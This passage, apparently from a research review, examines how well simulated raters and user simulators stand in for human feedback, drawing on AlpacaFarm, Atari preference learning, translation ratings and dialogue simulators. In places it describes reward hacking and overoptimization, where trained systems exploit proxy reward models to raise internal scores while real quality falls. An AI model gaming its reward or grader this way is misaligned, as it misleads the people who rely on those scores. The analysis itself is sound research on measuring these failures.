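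Their reweighting also needs no new texts, whereas a trained system has to produce them. Choi and colleagues trained a language model and used a separate reward model to estimate its gain, which was about half what ideal reweighting would achieve at the same distance.

### What the gold model leaves out

A closed simulation can show how a learner comes to exploit its own model of a rater. The rater's standard is fixed and known, so fatigue or a change of taste cannot explain a gold score that falls while the internal score rises. The simulation can also supply more ratings than people could. Coste and colleagues' best-of-n test needed gold scores for 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. At a dollar per judgement, the low end of Lambert's estimate, 12.5 million human ratings would have cost $12.5 million.

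The simulation treats the gold model's scores as correct even when they are mistaken. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the system answered "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it gave an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher internal score but a gold score of −0.34, and the simulation correctly recorded this as overoptimization. With n = 30,000, the answer was a pothole, which most people would call wrong, but its gold score was 0.55, so it counted as an improvement over the sponge.

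The difference between the internal score I and the human score H has two parts:

I − H = (I − G) + (G − H),

where G is the gold score. The simulation measures only I − G. If an answer scores 3 on the internal model, 2.5 on the gold model and 1 with people, the simulation shows an error of 0.5 when the real error is 2. Raychev and colleagues found a possible case in one of their successful writers. It had a high rating from the gold model, but 94% of its stories began with the same line. A reader of one story might not mind, while a reader of twenty certainly would.

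Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can also differ from what people want, because raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to meet their wishes. Replacing the gold model with paid raters would therefore remove the gap between the model and human labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want.

Related models tend to share mistakes, which makes those mistakes harder to notice in a simulation. Both reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment had the GPT-3 architecture, and both in Raychev and colleagues' came from the Qwen3 family. Their simulations may therefore understate overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* provides some evidence of this. A judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less of the problem than an outside language model did. The outside model can't replace human raters, but its disagreement suggests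 that the first judge was too lenient.

A few researchers have compared their gold judge with people. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the authors scored answers from 24 randomly chosen points in various training runs. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the same written scoring guide as the judge, so the check shows only that the judge applied the guide much as they did, and users may want something the guide omits. It is also impossible to tell from a single average whether the judge gets worse late in training, when the answers are least like those it learned from. Scoring early and late answers separately would test this, and most of the human effort should go to the late ones.

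## Paired experiments: the same learning methods with simulated and human feedback

In a paired experiment, researchers train the same learning methods twice, once on a proxy's ratings and once on people's, and compare the results. The wallpaper developer could run six versions of the program with the proxy and then with real customers, and check whether the same version performs best both times. A closed simulation cannot measure this ranking agreement because no people take part. But paired experiments take the human time that a proxy is meant to save, so they tend to test few methods or include only one human run of each.

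### Two pipelines in AlpacaFarm

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaFarm, their simulator, with crowdworkers. They took LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on 10,000 example answers. This starting model then wrote two answers to each of 10,000 new instructions. Simulated raters and crowdworkers separately chose the better answer in each pair, and four methods learned from both sets of choices:

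- PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, trains the language model on a reward model's scores, with a KL penalty.
- Best-of-1,024 is best-of-n sampling with n = 1,024 and the same kind of reward model.
- Expert iteration selects answers in the same way, then trains the language model to write more like them.
- Binary FeedME has no reward model and simply trains the language model on the preferred answer from each pair.

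The simulated raters were 13 combinations of a model and a prompt. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format, number of worked examples and how many pairs the model judged at once. Two told GPT-4 to favour long or short answers. To imitate people's inconsistency, the software replaced half of the choices with random ones. A random choice matches the original half the time, so this reversed 25% of the labels.

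Each finished system then answered 805 instructions, and raters chose between its answers and Davinci003's. Simulated raters, now without the coin tosses, judged the systems trained on simulated labels, and crowdworkers judged those trained on human labels. The experiment therefore compares simulated with human feedback across both training and judging.

The crowdworkers cost $3,000 for the training labels and $242 for each system they judged, or about $5,400 in total for ten systems. Dubois and colleagues chose 16 crowdworkers from 34 candidates, and all 16 had agreed with the researchers' own answers more than 70% of the time. They later removed one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Guessing would give the same rate, so the removal was probably justified, but it meant using one of the proxy's own models to filter the people who would validate the proxy.

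### How closely the rankings matched

The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each system won against Davinci003.

| System | Simulated pipeline | Human pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| LLaMA 7B with 52,000 example answers | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Starting model (10,000 example answers) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
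| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| Original LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. For n systems this is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Here two pairs of neighbours swap places, so d is 1 for four systems, and the correlation is 1 − 24/990 = 0.98.

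That figure includes four models that Dubois and colleagues had not trained. Almost any rater would rank GPT-4 first and the original LLaMA 7B last. Without the four, six systems remain, the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent systems, and the correlation is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Two of the six learned only from example answers. The other four learned from ratings, and both pipelines ranked them in the same order. Two unrelated rankings of four methods would match one time in 24, so this is good evidence, though the sample is very small.

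The sample also leaves out Quark and binary reward conditioning, which did poorly in simulation during development, so nobody tested them with people. If a good method had done poorly only because the simulator was inaccurate, this experiment would not have revealed it.

One of the two swaps could easily be due to chance. The starting model had a higher win rate than the version with 52,000 examples under human raters (44.3% vs. 40.7%) but a lower one under simulated raters (36.7% vs. 39.2%). Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two has a standard error of about 2.4, and neither gap is large relative to that.

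The other swap is between ChatGPT and PPO. PPO was slightly ahead in the human pipeline, with a win rate of 55.1% against 52.9%, while ChatGPT led by 14.6 points in the simulated one. Each pipeline trained its own PPO model, so the two PPO scores belong to different models. When people judged the PPO model trained on simulated labels, it won only 43% of its comparisons, well below ChatGPT. Human and simulated raters therefore both ranked ChatGPT above that model. The swap comes mainly from training, since human labels produced a much better PPO model than simulated ones did.

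The simulated raters also judged differently from people. They scored GPT-4 and ChatGPT 8 to 9 points higher than people did, even though the two models were the same in both pipelines. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated raters preferred answers from the model they ran on, and nine of the 13 simulated raters ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

The methods ranked in the same order with simulated and human feedback, but the size of the effect sometimes differed greatly. Compared with the starting model, PPO gained 10.1 points in simulation and 10.8 with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation but only 1.4 with people, a gain that chance could explain. Binary FeedME made no difference in simulation and lost 6.4 points with people. A developer with only the simulated results would have picked the best method, but would also have thought expert iteration worthwhile and binary FeedME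 harmless.

### A rater that agrees with people but varies too little

The pool of 13 raters agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and a single crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others on 66%. Single GPT-4 prompts did about as well as the pool, and the best one reached 68%. By agreement rate alone, the pool and the coin tosses would seem unnecessary.

The difference appears when raters judge the same pair repeatedly. Dubois and colleagues took the majority of three judgements and measured how often a further judgement contradicted it. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.1 for the single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the pool, and 0.43 for the pool with coin tosses.

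This variation changed the experiment's results. With human labels, stronger optimization first raised the win rate and then lowered it, the same overoptimization seen earlier in closed simulations with gold reward models. The pool with coin tosses reproduced this decline. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate kept rising and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, but PPO beat it by more than 4 points with people. People also gave best-of-16 a win rate of 51%, so generating 64 times as many answers had not improved the result.

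With a consistent rater, the internal preference model makes fewer errors than it would with Ines, who sometimes contradicts herself, so a long search has fewer errors to exploit. A developer who had tested only with the consistent proxy would let the program search for too long.

Random label flips caused most of the effect. Without them, even the varied pool of 13 showed no decline as the number of answers grew. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and kept 25% because it was the lowest that produced overoptimization. The simulator's decline is therefore partly the result of a deliberate choice. It would be stronger evidence if they had first measured the flip rate in people and then predicted the decline. The experiment does show that random errors can produce such a decline, but people's errors may have patterns that random flips lack, as the judgements of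 harm discussed earlier suggest.

### Settings and trained models

Dubois and colleagues found that PPO needed different hyperparameters for simulated and human labels. The coefficient that sets the strength of the KL penalty was 0.002 with simulated labels and 0.02 with human labels. This less prominent result is the most relevant to DeepDrummer's developers, who used a proxy to choose hyperparameters.

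They attribute such differences to the scale of the reward model's scores, which depends on how consistent the labels are. Suppose 95% of careful choices favour answer A over answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the reward model should learn a score difference of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. If 25% of the labels are then flipped at random, only 72.5% favour A, and the difference shrinks to ln(0.725/0.275) = 0.97. The same KL penalty is now three times as large relative to the score difference, so the developer has to reduce the penalty. Human labels contain errors too, so the example explains the direction of the change better than its tenfold size.

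AlpacaFarm therefore supports a limited use of proxies in tuning. The researchers used the simulation to find ranges of settings to try, then retuned PPO's penalty coefficient on human labels. The published win rate is for the retuned version, so it doesn't show how much worse PPO would have done with the coefficient from the simulation. The match in rankings is evidence that simulation can guide the choice of method, but it provides little evidence about whether exact settings can be copied.

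Models trained on simulated labels did worse with people than models trained on human labels:

| PPO's training labels | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No PPO (starting model) | 44% |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 43% |

Here the more consistent proxy did better. The reward model learned wrong preferences from the random flips that made the pool realistic, and PPO on those labels produced a model no better than the starting one. Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. To test how a system will handle Ines's feedback, a developer should include her inconsistency in the proxy, but should leave those errors out if the finished program will go to customers without further training.

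### The limits of the 2023 result

Dubois and colleagues list several limits. The instructions were fairly simple and needed only one reply, all the trained systems started from LLaMA 7B, and the human feedback came from a small group of crowdworkers. The simulator also requires a rater much stronger than the system under test, which is available to a university laboratory but not to a company training the strongest model available.

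The rankings may have matched partly because the crowdworkers and the simulated raters both favored long answers. The crowdworkers chose the longer answer in 62% of pairs, and the simulated raters did so in 64%. Both also preferred answers with lists, the crowdworkers 69% of the time and the simulated raters 63%. Training on preferences lengthened the answers, from an average of 278 characters for the starting model to 570 for best-of-16. A method that produces longer answers could therefore gain in both pipelines whether or not the answers are more useful. This shared preference makes the proxy better at predicting crowdworkers' choices, but it might not predict the choices of readers who want short answers.

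Length also matters to PPO's narrow victory over ChatGPT, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay under 1,000 characters. In a related test with slightly different simulated raters and no such limit, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons with Davinci003, while PPO won 44%.

All of the simulated raters came from models that are now several generations old. Han and Kim's 2026 study showed that current models differ widely in how well they reproduce people's rankings of systems. That study corresponds to the judging half of AlpacaFarm and did not train systems on the judges' choices, so it cannot establish whether a current proxy would rank learning methods correctly or reveal overoptimization.

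The 25% flip rate also applies only to the raters and the 10,000 comparisons of 2023. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models share more errors, so a pool of current models may vary less than the old one did. A developer would need to remeasure the variation in both the pool and the intended users.

### Scripted and human raters on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. Their scripted rater judged clips by the simulator's reward or the game's score, while contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and judged the clips by eye.

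On most of the eight robot tasks, a human comparison was between 50% and 100% as useful as a scripted one. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as 5,500 scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted ones. A developer who used the scripted rater to estimate how many human ratings a system needs could therefore underestimate the number by up to a factor of two.

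Christiano and colleagues suspected that contractors' mistakes and disagreements contributed to that gap, as did the uneven pace of their work, which has little to do with their preferences. If a contractor answers many questions in one sitting and then takes a break, the ratings are concentrated on what the agent was doing at that time. A scripted rater answers immediately, so a test that uses one doesn't reproduce this problem.

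In other tasks, tests with the scripted rater underestimated how well human feedback would work. People were clearly better than the scripted rater at training a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it can learn little from the score. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and their agent did better than one trained on the score itself with the same algorithm. In Qbert, by contrast, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

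Each of these human results comes from a single run, and a later experiment suggests caution about the results for individual games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a different learning algorithm, and their agents imitated an expert player before learning from up to 6,800 comparisons. Across nine games, human feedback was better than scripted feedback only in Beamrider. It was clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and similar in most of the others.

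Enduro and Qbert were no longer exceptions in the later study. Its agents had seen an expert play, so they depended less on raters to lead them to good moves. This suggests that whether a scripted rater gives results that are too optimistic or too pessimistic for a game depends on the learning method as well as the game, although the contractors were probably different too and the human results again came from single runs. That would make it hard to measure a proxy's error once and then correct for it when testing new methods.

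Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a low score:

1. The internal preference model does not fit the ratings.
2. The agent fails to maximize the reward that the model predicts.
3. The rater makes mistakes.
4. The rater wants something other than a high score.

A perfect scripted rater rules out mistakes and different wishes, so the difference between the paired runs comes from these two causes. To separate them, the researchers also ran the scripted rater with a set share of wrong answers.

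In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration, results were very sensitive to wrong labels, and the human rater also penalized the character's death, which costs no points in the game. The rater also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", though it should have helped. The agent kept repeating a fruitless action because the internal preference model scored it highly. A scripted rater that follows the points never gives this kind of encouragement, even if it makes random errors.

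Both Atari studies measured success in game points, which favors the scripted rater because it bases its answers on those points. If people would rather see a character survive, an agent that learns this from them may score lower and still please them more. The Atari results therefore show how well people can teach an agent to score points, but not whether people would like the way it plays. In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, people judged the systems that had learned from people.

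### A scripted rater that favours older methods

A scripted rater can also distort a comparison between methods. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of internal preference model for robot tasks. The standard model assigns each moment of a clip a reward based only on that moment, then adds up the rewards. The second also takes earlier moments into account. The third, the paper's own Preference Transformer, does this too and learns how much weight to give each moment.

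All three learned from the same human comparisons, and each then supplied the rewards for training a robot. The table shows the average scores and, for comparison, the scores from training on the task's own reward. The first two columns are scores relative to an expert's, and the third is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Source of the reward | Maze | Walking and hopping | Handling objects |
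|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Standard model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Model with earlier moments | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a scripted rater. Preference Transformer did well with both kinds of rater, but the two older models did better with the scripted rater on some easy tasks, such as walking and hopping. A developer who tested only with the scripted rater would have seen less reason to switch to the new model.

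This is partly because the script adds up the task's rewards over each clip, giving every moment equal weight, and picks the clip with the higher total. The standard model assumes that people judge clips the same way. The script and the model under test therefore share their main simplification, as in the inverse crime described earlier, so the test does not expose the weakness that Preference Transformer was designed to fix.

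The human and scripted raters also often disagreed about individual pairs. In the maze, for example, people considered which way the robot was heading, but the script did not. Kim and colleagues warn that tests with scripted raters can be misleading and call for a new benchmark.

The human raters were the researchers themselves. They knew the robots well and may have judged clips in ways that suited the model they had designed. Customers or crowdworkers might give noisier answers and change the size of the model's lead.

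The robots learned from fixed recordings, so Kim and colleagues could use each set of human labels for eight training runs. Their averages are less affected by chance in training than the single runs with human feedback on Atari, although all eight runs share any quirks in the labels. Fixed recordings also remove the feedback loop in which early ratings change what the rater sees next. A developer can use this method to get many repeats from a small amount of human labeling, but only by testing the preference model separately from the interactive program.

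### Simulated ratings and real stars for translations

Research on machine translation provides an example of a method that learned from simulated ratings but not from real ones. The simulated side had looked promising even with fairly realistic noise. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, started with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. They then distorted the scores in three ways to imitate people:

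- Rounding turned the scores into a few grades, like stars.
- Random noise made the ratings of equally good translations differ.
- A power function, s^ρ with s between 0 and 1, made the rater harsh (ρ above 1) or generous (ρ below 1).

To set the noise, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translated sentences that several people had each rated from 0 to 100. People agreed most about very good and very bad translations. For an average rating s, the fitted standard deviation was

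0.64s − 0.02 if s is below 50, and 67 − 0.67s otherwise.

For a translation with an average rating of 30, the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of about 19, so roughly two thirds of them fall between 11 and 49.

With undistorted ratings, one pass of learning raised the average BLEU score by 2.82 points for German to English and 1.08 for Chinese to English. Noise at the human level reduced these gains by about 30%. Rounding the ratings to six or more grades had no effect, and the systems still improved by at least a point with only two grades. Harsher or more generous ratings had little effect except at the extreme of ρ = 4, which turns a score of 0.3 into 0.008. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that their method could cope with realistic human ratings, but no person rated translations during learning.

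A year later, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to learn from real ratings on the shopping site eBay. Shoppers had given about 148,000 ratings, from one to five stars, to Spanish translations of 69,412 product titles. The researchers trained translation models on these ratings and, in a separate simulation, on BLEU scores for 62,162 titles. They tested a direct method, which makes highly rated translations more likely, and a second method that also trains a network to estimate ratings for new translations. As a control, they shuffled the ratings among the translations.

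| Learning method | BLEU after simulated ratings | BLEU after eBay stars |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Direct | 30.2 | 28.2 |
| Direct, with shuffled ratings | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| With estimated ratings | 31.1 | 28.4 |

In the simulation, both methods improved the translations, and shuffling the feedback removed the direct method's gain. With human star ratings, neither method helped, and the direct method did no better than it did with shuffled ratings. The method that used estimated ratings produced translations that needed more editing than the starting system's.

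The two experiments differed in more than the source of the ratings. The simulated ratings were for the starting system's own translations, while shoppers had rated those of eBay's existing system, and some of the learning settings differed. The control with shuffled ratings makes these differences less worrying, because in each experiment it used the same translations and settings as the direct method. Using the correct ratings instead of shuffled ones raised the score by 2 BLEU points in the simulation and made no difference in the eBay experiment.

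To find out why, Kreutzer and colleagues asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the titles again. The correlation between their average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05, practically zero. For example, shoppers gave one star to the title of a bean seed listing that the experts rated at 4.66. The shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or the purchase. The experts also agreed poorly with one another, so part of the problem is that product titles, mostly strings of keywords, are hard to rate.

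None of the three distortions in the earlier simulation covers this kind of failure. Under rounding and harshness, better translations still score at least as high as worse ones, and the random noise averages out. But ratings of the product or the purchase may be no higher for better translations. Nguyen and colleagues fitted their noise to paid raters who saw a reference translation and answered a question about its meaning. A proxy based on those raters models people doing that task, and shoppers glancing at a title may behave quite differently.

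Nguyen and colleagues' method might still have done better on eBay than the methods Kreutzer and colleagues tested there, because it tries new translations as it learns, while those methods had to learn from a fixed log. The contrast is therefore more evidence about the ratings than about which learning method is better.

Shoppers' searches were more useful than their star ratings. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. The average share of matching words rose from 46% for the starting system to 68% with this reward. A system trained on the same titles without the reward reached 63%, so much of the improvement came from seeing product titles, but the searches added a further gain that the star ratings had not. A developer choosing which human response to imitate may therefore do better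 with a proxy for what customers do than with one for the ratings they give.

### A simulated test of a rating interface

The previous examples used a proxy to test a learning method. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used simulated raters to test an interface that people use to compare two long answers from a language model. The interface breaks the answers into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two answers.

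In the simulation, a language model scored the helpfulness of either the full answers or the separate claims. The Boltzmann rule described earlier then turned these scores into choices, with the rationality parameter β ranging from 0 (pure guessing) to 10. On 50 pairs of answers, splitting the text, ranking the claims and linking them gave the most accurate choices overall. When β was below 2, even splitting the text alone was better than showing it whole. Shi and colleagues took this to suggest that the interface would help uncertain raters most.

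The formula may have created part of this advantage. The paper describes an answer's score as an average over its claims, but the printed formula adds the claims' scores together. If one answer scores 0.8 and the other 0.6, a simulated rater who reads the full texts with β = 1 picks the better one 55% of the time. If each answer has eight claims with those scores and the scores are added, the totals are 6.4 and 4.8, and the rater picks the better one 83% of the time. The rater has no more information than before, but multiplying all the scores by eight has the same effect as multiplying β by eight. If the simulation used sums, it would favour the new interface most at low values of β, which is where Shi and colleagues found the clearest benefit.

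The study with people provides independent support. Each of 160 participants made five comparisons with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched the preferences recorded in the dataset 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one (p = 0.03). The gain rose to 6.4 points when responses from people who said they were completely certain were excluded. This fits the simulation's prediction, although a person who reports being unsure may not be choosing at random, whereas a simulated rater with a low β is.

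The evidence for the individual features is weaker. In a further test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without links and 63.0% without ranking. With only 108 answers per version, each figure has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

People also took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with the new interface. The simulation could not have predicted this delay because its raters had no reading time. For a team with a fixed budget, the extra time could mean fewer ratings, so the learning system might get less information even if each rating is more accurate.

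## Transfer experiments: training against one simulated user, testing on others and on people

Unlike a paired experiment, a transfer experiment keeps the learning method the same and changes the simulated user. The developer trains one copy of the system with each simulated user, then tests every copy with all the simulated users and, if the budget allows, with people.

With three wallpaper proxies, the developer would get three trained programs and nine scores, one for each program with each proxy. The scores form a table with a row for each proxy used in testing and a column for each one used in training. The diagonal holds each program's score with the proxy used to train it. That score may be too high, because the program may have learned to score well only with that proxy.

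Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. Shi, Qian and colleagues point out in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) that a system trained with a demanding simulator can score lower than one trained with an easy simulator and still serve real people better.

### A strategy that worked with one simulated traveller

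*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) reports such a test on a spoken-dialogue system for booking flights. The system needed the departure and destination cities, the date and the time. In each turn it could ask for a detail, confirm it explicitly ("Did you say London?") or confirm it implicitly by mentioning it in passing ("Flying to London"). It learned by trial and error, gaining 20 points for a complete booking and losing one for every turn.

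Schatzmann and colleagues trained three user models on the same 697 recorded conversations between people and four existing booking systems:

- The Bigram model looks only at the system's last action and draws a reply according to how often people gave it after that action.
- The Levin model allows only selected pairs of action and reply. After a question about the date, for example, it has one probability that the user gives the date and others for how many further details the user volunteers.
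- The Pietquin model extends the Levin model with a simple goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

For the tests, a strategy earned 25 points for each detail it obtained and another 25 for confirming it, minus one point per turn. The best of the four existing systems, all with hand-written strategies, averaged 108.2 in the recordings. The learned strategies compared as follows:

| Simulated user in the test | Bigram strategy | Pietquin strategy |
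|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 129.9 | no significant difference |
| Pietquin | 62.9 | clearly above 129.9 |

The strategy learned from the Bigram user model appears to be 20% better than the best hand-written one when tested on that model, but it is much worse than good hand-written strategies when tested on the Pietquin model. Its score also falls sharply on the Levin model. The strategies learned from the Levin and Pietquin models still work well on the Bigram model.

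The strategy trained against the Bigram model often confirmed a detail implicitly without asking a question. In the recordings, people often replied to turns that contained an implicit confirmation, so the Bigram model replies too. It cannot learn that "Flying to London" needs no answer when it stands alone. The Pietquin user usually stays silent after such a turn, so the system wastes many turns waiting.

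### Faults that all the simulators share

Cross-testing exposed this fault because the three user models treat implicit confirmations differently. But no test in the table penalized a strategy for overloading the user, because none of the models reflects how rarely people answer many questions at once. All three learned strategies began by asking for all four details at once, and on average they requested more than 90% of the missing details in each turn, compared with 24% to 43% for the existing systems.

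Cross-testing can reveal a proxy's bias only if the other proxies do not share it. If three wallpaper proxies all overrate stripes, a program that draws too many stripes will score well with all three.

Schatzmann and colleagues therefore ran a check without a simulated user. For 643 recorded conversations, they measured how closely the system's actions resembled each learned strategy and whether more similar conversations scored higher. The correlations were 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram, the same order as in the simulations. They treat the Bigram figure as statistically insignificant because it is below 0.195, but that threshold suits a sample of about 100. For 643 conversations the threshold is about 0.08, so even the Bigram strategy had some support in the recordings. The check also revealed little about overloading, because the existing systems asked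 for far fewer details at a time.

### Training under harder conditions

Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, varied the conditions as well as the user. Their cooperative user replied with probabilities estimated from recorded conversations. The uncooperative one chose every possible reply equally often, including silence. Speech recognition made few errors in low noise and more in high noise. The table shows the average reward over 1,000 test conversations:

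| Tested with | Trained: cooperative, low noise | Trained: cooperative, high noise | Trained: uncooperative, low noise | Trained: uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.7 | 74.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.6 | 50.1 | 21.1 | 25.4 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.7 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 10.0 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 10.2 |

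The highest number lies on the diagonal only in the second row, though one would expect it there in every row. The strategy learned from cooperative users in high noise was best in three of the four conditions. Lemon and Liu conclude that a developer who does not know how noisy the real setting will be should train for high noise.

They also write that strategies learned from uncooperative users work well with cooperative ones, but not vice versa. The table provides little support for this. In high noise, the strategies learned from uncooperative users earned only about 40% to 50% as much with cooperative users as the other two. The best strategy with uncooperative users in high noise was one learned from cooperative users.

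When a strategy trained under other conditions outscores the one trained under the test conditions, the learner trained under the test conditions must have missed a better strategy. A transfer table therefore reflects both how the simulated users differ and how well each training run went. Lemon and Liu's significance tests account for random variation in the test conversations but not in training.

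### The same assistant with four simulated users

Neither of these studies tested its strategies on people. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, ran both a cross-test and a test with real users. They compared systems trained with two simulators, one following hand-written rules and one a neural network trained on recorded conversations. Systems trained with the neural network did better in both tests. This agreement is encouraging, but with only two simulators to compare, the tests would agree half the time by chance.

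A larger comparison followed in 2026, when Suh, Raj and colleagues published *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulated users were versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- **Plain role-play:** a prompt gives the model a goal and tells it to act as a human user.
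- **Real opening:** the first message comes from a real conversation, and the role-playing model writes the rest.
- **Personas:** the conversation has a real opening, and the prompt often adds a character, such as an impatient user or a careless typist.
- **Fine-tuned:** the conversation has a real opening, and the model has learned to write like a user from about 269,000 conversations in WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT.

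The simulated users wrote messages but gave no ratings. Two other language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistant learned to raise the average of the two scores. One training run took about three days and 100,000 simulated conversations.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the assistants' help. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time. Ties counted as half a win.

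| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user vs. trained with plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People detected no improvement from training with the role-playing model, much as PPO trained on AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated labels did no better with people than its starting model. Training with the fine-tuned user helped, though people still preferred the other assistant about 40% of the time. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as personal and attentive to context, but some found it too long or too literary. They liked the complete drafts from the assistant trained with the role-playing model but complained that it was stiff and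 full of bullet points.

### The cross-simulator table

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with every simulated user. They added a second fine-tuned simulated user, which was trained on later conversations with mostly different ChatGPT models and was not used to train the assistants. The scores are the two judges' averages, rescaled to 0–100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained: plain role-play | Trained: real opening | Trained: personas | Trained: fine-tuned |
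|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The pattern resembles the one from 2005. If the developers had tested only with the plain role-playing user, the four trained assistants would have looked almost equal. With the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on plain role-play scores almost 10 points below the best one.

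The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user has the highest score in every row. Its 6-point lead in the last row may be partly due to the similarity between the two fine-tuned users, which learned in the same way from the same kind of conversation. That similarity cannot explain its smaller lead of 0.2 to 1.0 points in the first three rows, where the assistant had never encountered the simulated user and the other assistants had the advantage.

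### Personas, size and longer conversations

The assistants trained with real openings, personas or larger simulators were tested on simulated users and on WildBench, but not on people. WildBench is a benchmark of 1,024 tasks taken from real conversations. For each task, language models check competing replies against a list of about 11 requirements, and the reply that meets more of them wins.

On WildBench, the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one was 55.4% after training with plain role-play, 59.9% with real openings, 61.3% with personas and 68.4% with the fine-tuned user. Most of the gain within role-play came from the real openings. In a direct comparison, there was no clear difference between the assistant trained with personas and the one trained with real openings alone, with the former winning 51.0% of the time. However, personas added about 2 points with both fine-tuned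 users in the cross-simulator table.

Training against a larger role-playing model did not produce a clearly better assistant. With personas, a newer model of 32 billion parameters raised the win rate against the untrained assistant from 61.3% to 63.3%, within the margin of error. Making the fine-tuned simulated user larger helped more, mainly at the largest size. The win rate was 67.9% with 7 billion parameters, 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more from people's messages.

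The researchers also compared simulated users' messages directly with people's. Assistants tended to be better when trained against simulators that wrote messages similar to people's in meaning and length and stopped at the right time. Similarity in average word length and capitalization did not track assistant quality, so a developer who picks a simulator because it imitates users' lower-case typing may gain nothing.

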